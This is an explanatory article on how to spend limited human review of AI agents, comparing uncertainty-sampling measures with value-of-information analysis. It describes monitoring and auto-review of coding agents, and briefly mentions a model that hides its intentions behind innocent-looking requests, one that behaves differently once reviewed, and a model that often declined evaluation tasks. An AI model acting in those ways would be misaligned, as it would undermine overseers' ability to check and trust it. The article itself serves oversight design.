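# Where to spend scarce human oversight of AI: decision-relevant uncertainty versus total uncertainty

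## Human review of AI systems and why it is scarce

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and can correct, stop or overrule it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Developers also build it into AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. At certain points the agent stops and waits for a person. Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term broadly, for people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data during a system's development or use.

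AI systems now take far more actions than people have time to review. If a reviewer can check fifty actions a day and the system takes several thousand, most will go unseen. Someone therefore has to choose which fifty to check, or write a rule for choosing them.

### Where human judgement enters

People's judgements reach an AI system in three main places, and a unit of effort buys something different in each.

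One use of human review is in training. A labeller reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. This choice, called a comparison, is the unit of effort, and a query is one such question put to one person. Developers use a large number of comparisons to build a reward model, which learns to score behaviour roughly as the labellers would. They then use its scores to train the model the public will use, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Nobody acts directly on a labeller's verdict about two particular responses, so it matters only if it shifts the scores and the shifted scores change what the final model does in conversations the labeller will never see. A label on two almost identical birthday poems may change nothing that anyone cares about, while a label on two ways of answering a question about drug doses could affect a great many answers.

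Monitoring comes after deployment and means checking the system's actions or outputs before they take effect, or soon after. The typical unit of review is an approval. For example, in its original default setting, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, as the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, works more freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and asks before doing something outside it, such as contacting a website. The reviewer's decision is immediate and covers only whether that action runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) breaks such a review into steps: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and continues as the reviewer directed.

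An auditor examines a sample of an AI system's behaviour to judge the system as a whole. The sample usually consists of transcripts, which are full logs of single attempts at a task, including the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to outside tools and what the tools returned. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute gave nine models 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts per model at each exercise, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Staff read a selection and noticed that one model, called "B4" in the paper, often declined the exercise instead of attempting it. They then used a program to search the transcripts and found that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts.

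The pass rate alone would have made B4's refusals look like failures of skill. After reading the transcripts, the institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the exercises it had refused. The reading mattered mainly because it changed what the institute could claim about the model, and people may rely on such claims when deciding whether a system is safe to release.

The three settings also overlap. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, the approvals and corrections people give an agent during ordinary use can become training data for the next model, so a single piece of feedback may inform two decisions.

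### How much there is to check

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If every researcher had spent the whole workday watching agents, they would have seen about a third of what the agents were doing. Runtime is a rough measure because an agent probably spends part of it waiting for other programs to finish. But agents also generate text and code faster than a person can meaningfully review them, so even a full-time watcher would fall behind.

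The use of AI agents is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of agents in the company's research department, measured by the amount of text they generate, had reached 56 times its November 2025 level by June 2026. Organizations probably could not hire and train reviewers at that pace.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses Codex internally. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the older manual setting, the agent would have stopped to ask the user about each of the other 720, which would take twelve hours of the user's time at one minute each. Under the newer setting, a separate AI agent reviewed all 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue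 after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore asked about three of the 10,000 actions, though Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the kind of work.

Reading time also limits audits, where each item is longer. Many of the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts from a single set of exercises ran to more than 10,000 words. If half of them did, reading that half once at 250 words a minute would take over 2,100 hours, more than a working year for one person.

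When people try to approve everything, their approvals seem to lose much of their meaning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, which would partly explain the high approval rate, but Anthropic also suspects that many users click without reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts, and OpenAI was doing much the same with its own reviewer, so neither company is a neutral source on how badly manual approval works. Still, the fact that users turn the checks off is good evidence that the checks take more attention than they want to give.

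In the same data, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Asking about a plan therefore changes what the agent does about thirteen times as often as asking for a single permission. Some rejections of plans will be matters of taste, though, and rejecting a plan does not necessarily prevent an accident.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for the general condition in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates the consequence with two imaginary guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person for review. Guard A sends five actions a day and Guard B sends five hundred. By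 the three-hundredth routine request, Guard B's reviewer is tired and likely to approve whatever comes next, so Guard B is less safe than it looks. Turan therefore treats human attention as a budget, since reviewing routine actions can leave too little attention for a dangerous one.

Automated reviewers greatly reduce the need for human review but don't eliminate it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could still submit a request that looks innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, which their reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. So even with good automation, someone has to decide which cases a person should review.

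### Beliefs, losses and defaults

To compare ways of making that decision, one needs a few notions from decision theory, and a kitchen is enough to introduce them.

A woman is baking a cake for an office party, and the recipe calls for walnuts. She half remembers that a new colleague has a nut allergy, and puts the chance at 5%. The colleague either has the allergy or does not, so the 5% is the woman's degree of belief, which is how strongly she suspects the allergy given what she knows.

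Next she needs a *loss* for each possible outcome, which is a number for how bad it is, given the action and the facts. Suppose serving walnuts has a loss of 100 if the person eating the cake has an allergy and 0 if they don't. Leaving the walnuts out has a loss of 1 either way, because the cake is a little duller. The *expected loss* of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by probability. This is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5 for the walnut cake and 1 for the plain cake. She should therefore leave the walnuts out, even though she thinks there is a 95% chance they would do no harm.

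She could also call the colleague and ask. The call stands for a human review: it takes some effort and might settle the matter. A case's *default action* is what happens to it without a review. If she always follows the recipe, the default is to add walnuts, with an expected loss of 5. If she always leaves nuts out when in doubt, the default is a plain cake, with an expected loss of only 1. Calling does more good if her default is to add the walnuts, even though her suspicion is equally strong either way.

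Software has defaults in this sense. When Claude Code asks permission for each command, a command that nobody approves does not run, but it does run if the checks are off. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks commands, the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. For those users, a command that no person looks at now runs if the check finds nothing wrong with it, whereas before it would have waited for approval.

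Her habit of leaving nuts out when in doubt is an example of a *policy*, a rule that determines what to do in each situation. In an AI system, the policy is usually a trained model rather than a written list of rules. An approval normally settles one action without changing the policy, but comparisons used to train a reward model can change the policy and therefore every later action.

All of these calculations depend on the 5%. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match frequencies. If the baker has had many such 5% suspicions, about one in 20 should have turned out to be right. Suppose that only one in 200 did. The expected loss of the walnut cake is then 0.5, and she has been baking dull cakes unnecessarily. Underestimating the risk would be worse. Anyone who uses an AI model's own probabilities to choose cases for human review takes the same risk, because reviewers will be directed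 away from the mistakes the model makes with confidence.

Turan assigns losses of this kind to a coding agent's actions. The loss is 50 for letting an action run that should have been blocked, 5 for letting one run that only needed approval, and 1 for stopping the agent over a safe action, because of the annoyance. Stopping it over an action that should be blocked also has a loss of 1. If an action has a 4% chance of belonging in the blocked class and is otherwise safe, letting it run has an expected loss of 0.04 × 50 = 2. Stopping it has a loss of 1, so the action should go to a person. At a 1% chance, the expected loss of letting it run falls to 0.5, so it should run without review. Turan chose the figure of 50, and a lower one would send fewer actions to the reviewer.

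A fixed penalty of 1 per interruption also leaves out the fact that, when reviews are limited, reviewing one case means another goes unreviewed. Each of two hundred actions, considered on its own, may be worth stopping the agent for, but the reviewer may have time for only twenty.

### Which cases should a person see?

Engineers give two reasons for calling in a person, both listed in *Agent-Native Applications*. An action may be consequential, such as one that nobody can undo, or the agent may face an ambiguity and need to know what the user wants. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that confirming every action can destroy the value of delegating, and sets researchers the task of drawing on human judgement "where it changes the decision boundary".

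The two reasons for review, doubt and consequence, often favor the same cases, because an agent that does not know what the user wants may be about to do something the user will regret. They can also favor different cases. An agent may be evenly split between two names for a new file when either would do, and nearly certain that a folder holds nothing of value when it is about to delete that folder permanently. Ranking by doubt is easier, since measures such as entropy can be computed from a model's probabilities without estimating harm. Ranking by consequence requires identifying the possible actions and judging how bad each could be. Should a fixed number of reviews go to the cases where the model is least sure, or to the cases where a person's answer could change the action that follows?

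## Total uncertainty: asking people about what the model is unsure of

The simplest rule is to send people the cases where the model is most uncertain. Researchers measure this uncertainty in several ways. Most of these measures capture total uncertainty, which is how spread out the model's beliefs are, regardless of what depends on them. Ensemble disagreement captures only the part that comes from several models giving different answers.

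### Five measures on one example

Suppose a model classifies a coding agent's commands as harmless, needing approval or forbidden. For a command to install a software package, it assigns a probability of 50% to harmless, 50% to needing approval and 0% to forbidden. For a command to upload a file to an outside website, it assigns 50% to harmless, 25% to needing approval and 25% to forbidden. Which classification is more uncertain?

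*Least confidence* is one minus the probability of the most likely class. It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both commands, so it can't distinguish them.

*Margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and a smaller gap means more uncertainty. The gap is 0 for the install and 0.25 for the upload, so by this measure the install is more uncertain.

*Shannon entropy* uses the whole distribution. It multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign (H = −Σ p log₂ p). It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The install has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit and the upload has 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, so by this measure the model is less sure about the upload. Entropy and margin can only conflict like this when there are three or more classes. With two, least confidence, margin and entropy all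 rank cases by how close the top probability is to one half.

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, so each answer must be assigned a number. With harmless as 0, needs approval as 1 and forbidden as 2, the variance is 0.25 for the install and about 0.69 for the upload. Unlike the other measures, variance depends on how far apart the possible answers are. If the install were equally likely to be harmless or forbidden, its variance would rise to 1, while its least confidence, margin and entropy would stay the same.

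*Ensemble disagreement* requires more than one model. Developers train a group of models, called an ensemble, for the same task, for example from different random starting points, and average their predictions. Suppose the probabilities above are averages over four models. For the install, each model gives 50% to harmless and 50% to needs approval, so they don't disagree. For the upload, two are certain that it is harmless, one that it needs approval and one that it is forbidden. Five of the six pairs of models therefore disagree, which readers couldn't tell from the averages alone.

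### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used such measures to choose which examples people label, a method they called uncertainty sampling. A person labels a few examples, and a developer trains a classifier on them. The classifier predicts a class for every unlabelled example, with a degree of certainty for each prediction. The person labels the example with the lowest certainty, the developer adds the new label to the training data and retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

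The method resembles an older strategy of training on the examples a classifier gets wrong. Without labels, nobody knows which examples those are, so the method uses the classifier's uncertainty to guess. As a result, examples the classifier gets wrong with high confidence get the lowest priority for labeling.

Ideally the person labels one example per round, because each label can change which examples remain uncertain. Lewis and Gale accept larger batches when scoring the examples takes a lot of computation. They also warn that without a reasonable first classifier, people may label more or less random examples for a long time before finding one from a rare class. Forbidden commands are probably rare in most agents' work, so this is a problem for oversight.

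A second difficulty is that the model may be unsure about things nobody needs it to know. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, point out that simple uncertainty measures are often highest for irrelevant examples. If the task is to tell dog breeds apart and the collection contains photographs of all sorts of animals, the model may well be most uncertain about a photograph of a lizard, and having a person label it would teach the model very little about dogs.

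### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The install and the upload also differ in why the model is unsure. Suppose half the company's reviewers want to approve each package before it is installed, and the other half are content to let it through. All four models have learned this split, and ten thousand more labels would only confirm it. This uncertainty is irreducible, or *aleatoric*. The training data contained hardly any uploads, so the models' predictions for them differ. A few labelled uploads would probably bring the models into agreement, which makes this uncertainty reducible, or *epistemic*.

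*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations to consulting several doctors. In one, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, the doctors give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The patient should be uncertain in both cases, but may want to respond differently.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the inputs the model has. In another example from Heiss and colleagues, a model predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes. More records of the same kind won't help, but adding the location would explain much of the difference. Similarly, the model might predict the verdict on an install much better if its inputs included which reviewer was on duty.

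### BALD: information about the model's parameters

Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that an answer would bring. To use it, one has to choose what the entropy is about, and a common choice is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an ensemble, this means uncertainty about which member is right. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to David MacKay's 1992 work. It is now known as BALD, after Bayesian active learning by disagreement, a method that Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011.

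BALD is the total entropy minus the average entropy given the parameters:

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)]

Here x is the case, y is its unknown label, θ is the parameters, and E_θ is the average over their possible values. For an ensemble, the first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average of the members' entropies.

For the install, the averaged prediction and each model's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so BALD is 1 − 1 = 0. The person's label is no evidence for one model over another, because all four gave it the same probability. For the upload, each model is certain, so its prediction has an entropy of 0 and BALD is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits. If all four had instead given the upload the same 50%, 25% and 25%, the total entropy would still be 1.5 bits, but BALD would be 0.

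When BALD is zero, the label has no value for training, but it can still decide the case at hand. The reviewer's answer settles whether this particular install should run, even though the model learns nothing from it about the next one.

### How far BALD can be wrong

Researchers often treat BALD as the reducible part of a model's uncertainty and the members' average entropy as the irreducible part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that BALD only estimates how far the uncertainty about predictions will eventually fall, and that it can be very inaccurate.

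One of their examples is a model that predicts the tosses of a fair coin without knowing that the coin is fair. Suppose the model starts by treating every bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of a toss, averaged over all the possible biases, is about 0.72 bits, which makes BALD about 0.28 bits. Anyone who took BALD as the reducible part would expect the entropy to fall to 0.72 bits with enough tosses. But the coin is fair, so none of the uncertainty is reducible. After a million tosses, the model will still give heads about 50%, and the entropy will still be about 1 bit. BALD is wrong here because it relies on future data predicted from the model's limited current information, and the error shrinks as real data come in.

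Estimates can also count reducible uncertainty as irreducible. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and used four standard methods to split the networks' uncertainty into the two parts. With three of the methods, much of the uncertainty counted as irreducible after 10 training examples had disappeared after 10,000. The split is therefore least trustworthy when there are few labels, which is when people most want advice on what to label.

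In the experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, using BALD to choose which examples to label produced better classifiers than using total entropy, even though total entropy was the better guide to how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. The paper suggests this is because BALD is a reasonable estimate of how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, and a labelling budget usually covers only a short run of labels.

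### EPIG: information about the predictions that matter

Even a perfect estimate of information about the parameters might be the wrong thing to maximise, because some of that information never affects a prediction anyone needs. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2023) show this with a model of an unknown curve, in which a reading is informative only about nearby points. The user wants to know the curve between 0 and 1, but takes M readings far away, at M, 2M, 3M and so on. Each reading gives roughly half a bit of information about the curve as a whole. As M grows, BALD goes to infinity, while the information about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

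Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, had already used the name, and they credit the underlying idea to MacKay as well. To calculate EPIG, one first needs a *target distribution*, which describes the cases the model will have to handle. EPIG is the amount by which a label is expected to reduce the entropy of the prediction for a case drawn at random from that distribution:

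EPIG(x) = E[ H[p(y\* | x\*)] − H[p(y\* | x\*, x, y)] ]

Here x is a case that the person could be asked to label and y is its label, while x\* is a target case and y\* is its label. The average is over target cases and over the labels that the person might give to x.

Suppose the target cases are all downloads. The two models that predicted the upload was harmless also give downloads a 100% probability of being harmless, and the other two give them a 100% probability of needing approval. The averaged prediction for a download is then 50% harmless and 50% needs approval, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A label for the upload would rule out one pair of models and reduce this entropy to zero, so the upload's EPIG is 1 bit. Its BALD was 1.5 bits because BALD also counts the half bit that would distinguish the third model from the fourth. EPIG leaves that out because those two models make the same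 prediction for downloads. If all four models did, the upload's EPIG would be zero.

Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth prove that EPIG can never exceed BALD, and they describe EPIG as a "filtered" BALD that keeps only the information relevant to the task.

In one of the 2023 experiments, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool of unlabelled images contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG's lead over BALD was much larger there than when all ten digits mattered. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) later compared the criteria on eleven datasets. One set of runs began with 20 randomly chosen labels and added 20 more in each of ten rounds. On the six text and image datasets, the classifier had to pick out one class from the rest. The table gives its final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

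| Dataset | BALD | Random choice | EPIG | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 70.8 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| AG News (news articles) | 69.9 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 63.6 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 77.9 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 66.7 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 86.7 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 75.5 | 85.5 | 92.0 | 94.7 |

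EPIG beat BALD by 9 to 17 percentage points on all six, and BALD did worse than choosing at random. The results were much closer on the other five datasets, which are tables of measurements, and BALD was ahead by less than three points on three of them.

Least confidence, the simplest measure of all, beat EPIG on every dataset in the table, which is the more awkward result for both criteria. Batching may be part of the reason, because the 20 highest-scoring examples can be near-duplicates, so labelling one makes the others redundant. Least confidence can have this problem too. Hu and Mussmann built a version of EPIG that guesses the label of each chosen example before choosing the next. This version narrowly beat least confidence on four of the six datasets but still lost on CIFAR-10 and iWildCam.

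These results are also hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding that BALD does better than total entropy, since entropy and least confidence rank examples in the same order when there are two classes. The models, datasets and batch sizes differed, and the best criterion probably depends on such details. The best criterion can even change during a run. *When, Where, How* (2026) reports that choosing examples for diversity worked best at the start, and choosing them for their effect on predictions worked best by the end, on fifteen datasets with a budget of 100 labels.

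### What EPIG leaves out

EPIG accounts for which predictions a model will have to make, but not for how people will use them. Hu and Mussmann show that choosing the label with the highest EPIG is the best policy, looking one label ahead, for a decision problem in which the final action is to announce a probability for each class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The calculation does not include actions such as running a command, blocking it or releasing a model.

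In the download example, two models classified downloads as harmless and two as needing approval, which gave the upload an EPIG of 1 bit. If the second pair had instead classified downloads as forbidden with certainty, the EPIG would still be 1 bit, because only the name of the class would change, not the probabilities. But with the losses that Turan assigned to a coding agent's actions, wrongly letting the download run would have a loss of 50 instead of 5.

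EPIG averages over target cases, so it also gives little weight to rare ones. If one future command in 10,000 can wipe a customer database, such commands get one ten-thousandth of the weight. A developer could put more of them into the target distribution. This might work quite well, but the developer would then be supplying the judgement about harm that the formula lacks.

### Why these measures are popular

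Least confidence, margin and entropy are appealing partly because they need little computation. EPIG needs more because it relates every candidate to many target cases. Hu and Mussmann limited each round to 10,000 candidates and 1,000 target cases. They mostly used two-class tasks because EPIG's computation grows with the square of the number of classes.

A company can also use these measures without deciding how harmful each outcome would be. To rank commands by expected harm, it would first have to decide how much worse a leaked file is than an hour of lost work, and its engineers and lawyers might never agree. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that it can be hard to know what the loss should be. Entropy does correspond to a particular loss, but people who use it don't have to justify that loss.

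Finally, the same ranking of cases by total uncertainty can serve many uses. A company might want a strict filter for commands that touch its live systems and a lenient one for a test environment where mistakes are easy to undo. If its staff label the commands the model is least sure about, both filters can use the model trained on those labels, each with its own threshold. Labels chosen to improve the strict filter's decisions around a 2% risk threshold might do little for the lenient filter, which blocks only above 40%.

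## Value of information: asking people what could change a decision

One can rank cases by how much a person's answer would improve the action that follows, rather than by the model's uncertainty. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation for business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

Howard objected that people were applying Shannon's measure of information to problems it didn't suit. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so if losing everything in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, learning that either has happened brings the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that a theory that leaves out consequences can't explain why uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

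### Perfect information

The value of information is the expected loss of the best action chosen now, minus the expected loss of the best action chosen after seeing the answer. If the answer settles the question completely, this is the value of perfect information:

VPI = min_a E[L(a, z)] − E[min_a L(a, z)]

Here a is an action, z is the unknown fact, L(a, z) is the loss, and E is the average over the possible facts. The first term is the expected loss when the person has to choose one action for all possible facts, and the second is the expected loss when they learn the fact first and choose the best action for it. The difference is the decision-relevant uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that better knowledge could remove by changing what the person does.

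In the walnut example, where the chance of an allergy is 5%, the baker's best choice without calling is the plain cake, with a loss of 1. If she calls the colleague and gets a reliable answer, she will bake the plain cake if there is an allergy and the walnut cake otherwise. Her expected loss falls to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so the call is worth 0.95. She shouldn't call if doing so adds a loss greater than 0.95.

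If she would otherwise have followed the recipe out of habit, the call lowers her expected loss from 5 to 0.05. Only 0.95 of that reduction is the value of information. The other 4 comes from leaving out the walnuts by default, which she could have done without calling. Similarly, if an AI agent runs commands that are too risky by its own estimates, changing the default may help more than reviewing the commands.

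The two cakes are equally good when the chance of an allergy is 1%, because the walnut cake's expected loss is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the other cake's. This 1% is the baker's *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action switches. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) derives the value of perfect information for any problem with two possible facts and two actions, where each action is best for one of the facts. If q is the probability and r is the threshold, the value is proportional to q(1 − r) when q is at or below r, and to (1 − q)r when q is above it.

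The value of asking is therefore highest at the threshold, wherever that is. For the baker, it is 0.99 when the probability of an allergy is 1%, 0.95 at 5% and only 0.5 at 50%, where entropy is highest. At 50%, half of her calls will only confirm her plan to bake a plain cake.

### Imperfect information

Most answers don't settle the question. For an answer y that may be wrong or incomplete, the formula becomes:

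VOI = min_a E[L(a, z)] − E_y[min_a E[L(a, z) | y]]

The person now chooses the best action given each possible answer, and E_y averages over those answers. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the same formula with payoffs instead of losses.

Suppose the baker can't reach the colleague, so she asks someone who often has lunch with them. This person gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there is an allergy. The chance of a yes is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. A yes raises the probability of an allergy to about 32%, and she bakes the plain cake. A no lowers it to about 0.6%, which is below her threshold, so she adds the walnuts and accepts an expected loss of about 0.58. Her average loss is 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.58, or about 0.64, so asking is worth 0.36.

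If the lunch companion were right only 80% of the time, asking would be worth nothing. Even a no would only lower the probability to 1.3%, which is still above the threshold, so she would bake the plain cake either way. The answer would still reduce the entropy of her belief by about 0.06 bits on average.

### Several answers together

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The cost of the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about $10,000. Learning the lowest rival bid would add about $281,000, although the entropies of the two quantities differ by just one bit. Learning both would add about $302,000, more than the two separate values combined, because knowing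 the cost is more useful to a company that also knows the bid it has to beat.

Answers can also make each other redundant. An exercise from Liang can be illustrated with a scanner that labels files safe or infected. A file is equally likely to be either, and the scanner is right 75% of the time. One scan raises a person's chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%, but a second, independent scan does not raise it further. If the second scan agrees with the first, the verdict stays the same, and if it disagrees, the probability of infection returns to 50%, so the person may as well keep the first verdict.

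Two further scans would help, however, since the majority of three is right about 84% of the time. Someone who valued scans one at a time would stop after the first and miss this improvement. Another of Liang's exercises, based on work by Margaret Meyer (1991), makes the second scan useful by biasing it towards the first result. In the most extreme version, the second scanner confirms every correct verdict and half of the wrong ones. A disagreement then proves that the first verdict was wrong, and accuracy rises to 87.5%.

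### Free information never hurts a Bayesian

A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible fact and updates it by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. For a Bayesian who minimises expected loss, the value of a free answer is never negative.

Let a₀ be the best action now. The person can still choose a₀ after any answer y, so the best action at that point can't have a higher expected loss than a₀:

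min_a E[L(a, z) | y] ≤ E[L(a₀, z) | y]

We then average both sides over the possible answers. The left-hand side becomes the expected loss when choosing after the answer. The right-hand side becomes E[L(a₀, z)], the expected loss of the best action now, because a Bayesian's current probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after the answer. The left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side, so the value of information is at least zero.

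The value of information is zero when a₀ would still be a best action after every possible answer. For example, if a company blocks every agent command that would delete a customer database, asking a reviewer whether a particular deletion looks well meant has no value for deciding whether to block it.

The theorem is about averages, so the baker could still wish she hadn't asked if the lunch companion says no when there is an allergy. The averages are also calculated from the decision-maker's own beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs and still be poor if those beliefs don't match reality. If the baker thinks the lunch companion is right 90% of the time, she expects to gain 0.36 by asking. But if the companion is really guessing and says no half the time, asking raises her true expected loss from 1 to 0.5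 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

### Where the theorem fails

The proof assumes that the person has a single probability for each fact. Someone who can't settle on one might consider a range of probabilities and choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, call this the robust Bayes or Γ-minimax rule. In terms of gains instead of losses, it is a maximin rule. Hearing an answer can leave people who follow this rule worse off, even if the answer is free.

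For example, a woman can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. The bet has an expected gain of 50 cents, so she would take it. A stranger in the next room may be wearing a hat, but she has no idea how likely that is. Before she bets, a friend offers to tell her whether the two facts "match", meaning either heads and a hat or tails and no hat.

If the friend says they match, the coin shows heads only if the stranger is wearing a hat. The probability of heads, which was exactly 50%, could now be anything from 0 to 100%. The same is true if the friend says they don't match. In the worst case she is sure to lose $1, so she turns the bet down whatever the friend says. She loses 50 cents in expected winnings by hearing the free answer, so she would pay not to hear it. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman (1993) call this widening of the range *dilation*. She could avoid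 the loss by committing in advance to ignore the friend, but following the rule would mean breaking that commitment once she has the answer.

The proof also assumes that asking changes only the person's beliefs, which can fail when other people respond to the information. Suppose one of two neighbouring houses will flood this winter, and each is equally likely to be the one. Paying for all the damage would be a loss of 10 for either owner, and paying for half would be a loss of 3, because a bill twice as large is more than twice as bad. The owners plan to share the damage, so each expects a loss of 3. If a free public forecast will identify the house before they sign the agreement, the owner of the safe house will back out, so before the forecast each owner expects a loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect on insurance in 1971. An AI system that behaves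 differently once its developers start reviewing it would break the same assumption.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Entropy and the value of information look like rival quantities, but the statistician Morris DeGroot showed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962) how to put them in one framework. It starts from a decision and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs p:

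h(p) = min_a E_p[L(a, z)]

If p_y stands for the beliefs after an answer y, then:

VOI = h(p) − E_y[h(p_y)]

The value of information is therefore the expected fall in uncertainty, provided we measure uncertainty by the loss that matters. For the baker, h is 1 before a reliable call and 0.05 on average afterwards. Frankel and Kamenica subtract the 0.05 at the outset, so their measure is zero when a person knows the facts, but this doesn't affect the value of any answer.

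Grünwald and Dawid call h a generalised entropy because it becomes Shannon's entropy under one particular loss, and variance or least confidence under others.

For variance, the action is to announce a number a, and the loss is the squared error (a − z)². If m is the mean of z, the expected loss is:

E[(a − z)²] = (a − m)² + Var(z)

The best number to announce is the mean, which makes the first term zero and leaves the variance.

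For entropy, the action is to announce a probability q(z) for each possible fact, and the loss is −log q(z), where z is the fact that turns out to be true. The expected loss is:

−Σ p(z) log q(z) = H(p) + Σ p(z) log[p(z)/q(z)]

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The person therefore does best by announcing their true beliefs, and the remaining loss is the entropy H(p).

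For least confidence, the action is to name one class, and the loss is 1 for any wrong class and 0 for the right one. Naming class a has an expected loss of 1 − p(a), which is lowest for the most likely class. The least-confidence score is that lowest expected loss, one minus the highest probability.

The table applies these losses to the earlier package install (50% harmless, 50% needing approval) and file upload (50% harmless, 25% needing approval, 25% forbidden). It also includes the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. The score sums the squared differences between each class's announced probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

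| Loss | Best action | Resulting uncertainty | Install | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Announce the mean | Variance | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Log loss | Announce the probabilities | Entropy | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Brier score | Announce the probabilities | 1 − Σp² | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 for any wrong class | Name the likeliest class | Least confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected reduction in entropy is the value of information to a forecaster judged by log score. BALD chooses the labels that would most improve that forecaster's expected score for predicting the model's parameters. People who rank cases by entropy and people who rank them by expected harm use the same formula with different losses, so they disagree about which loss to use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that people who face different decisions shouldn't necessarily measure uncertainty in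 the same way.

### Which decisions does entropy fit?

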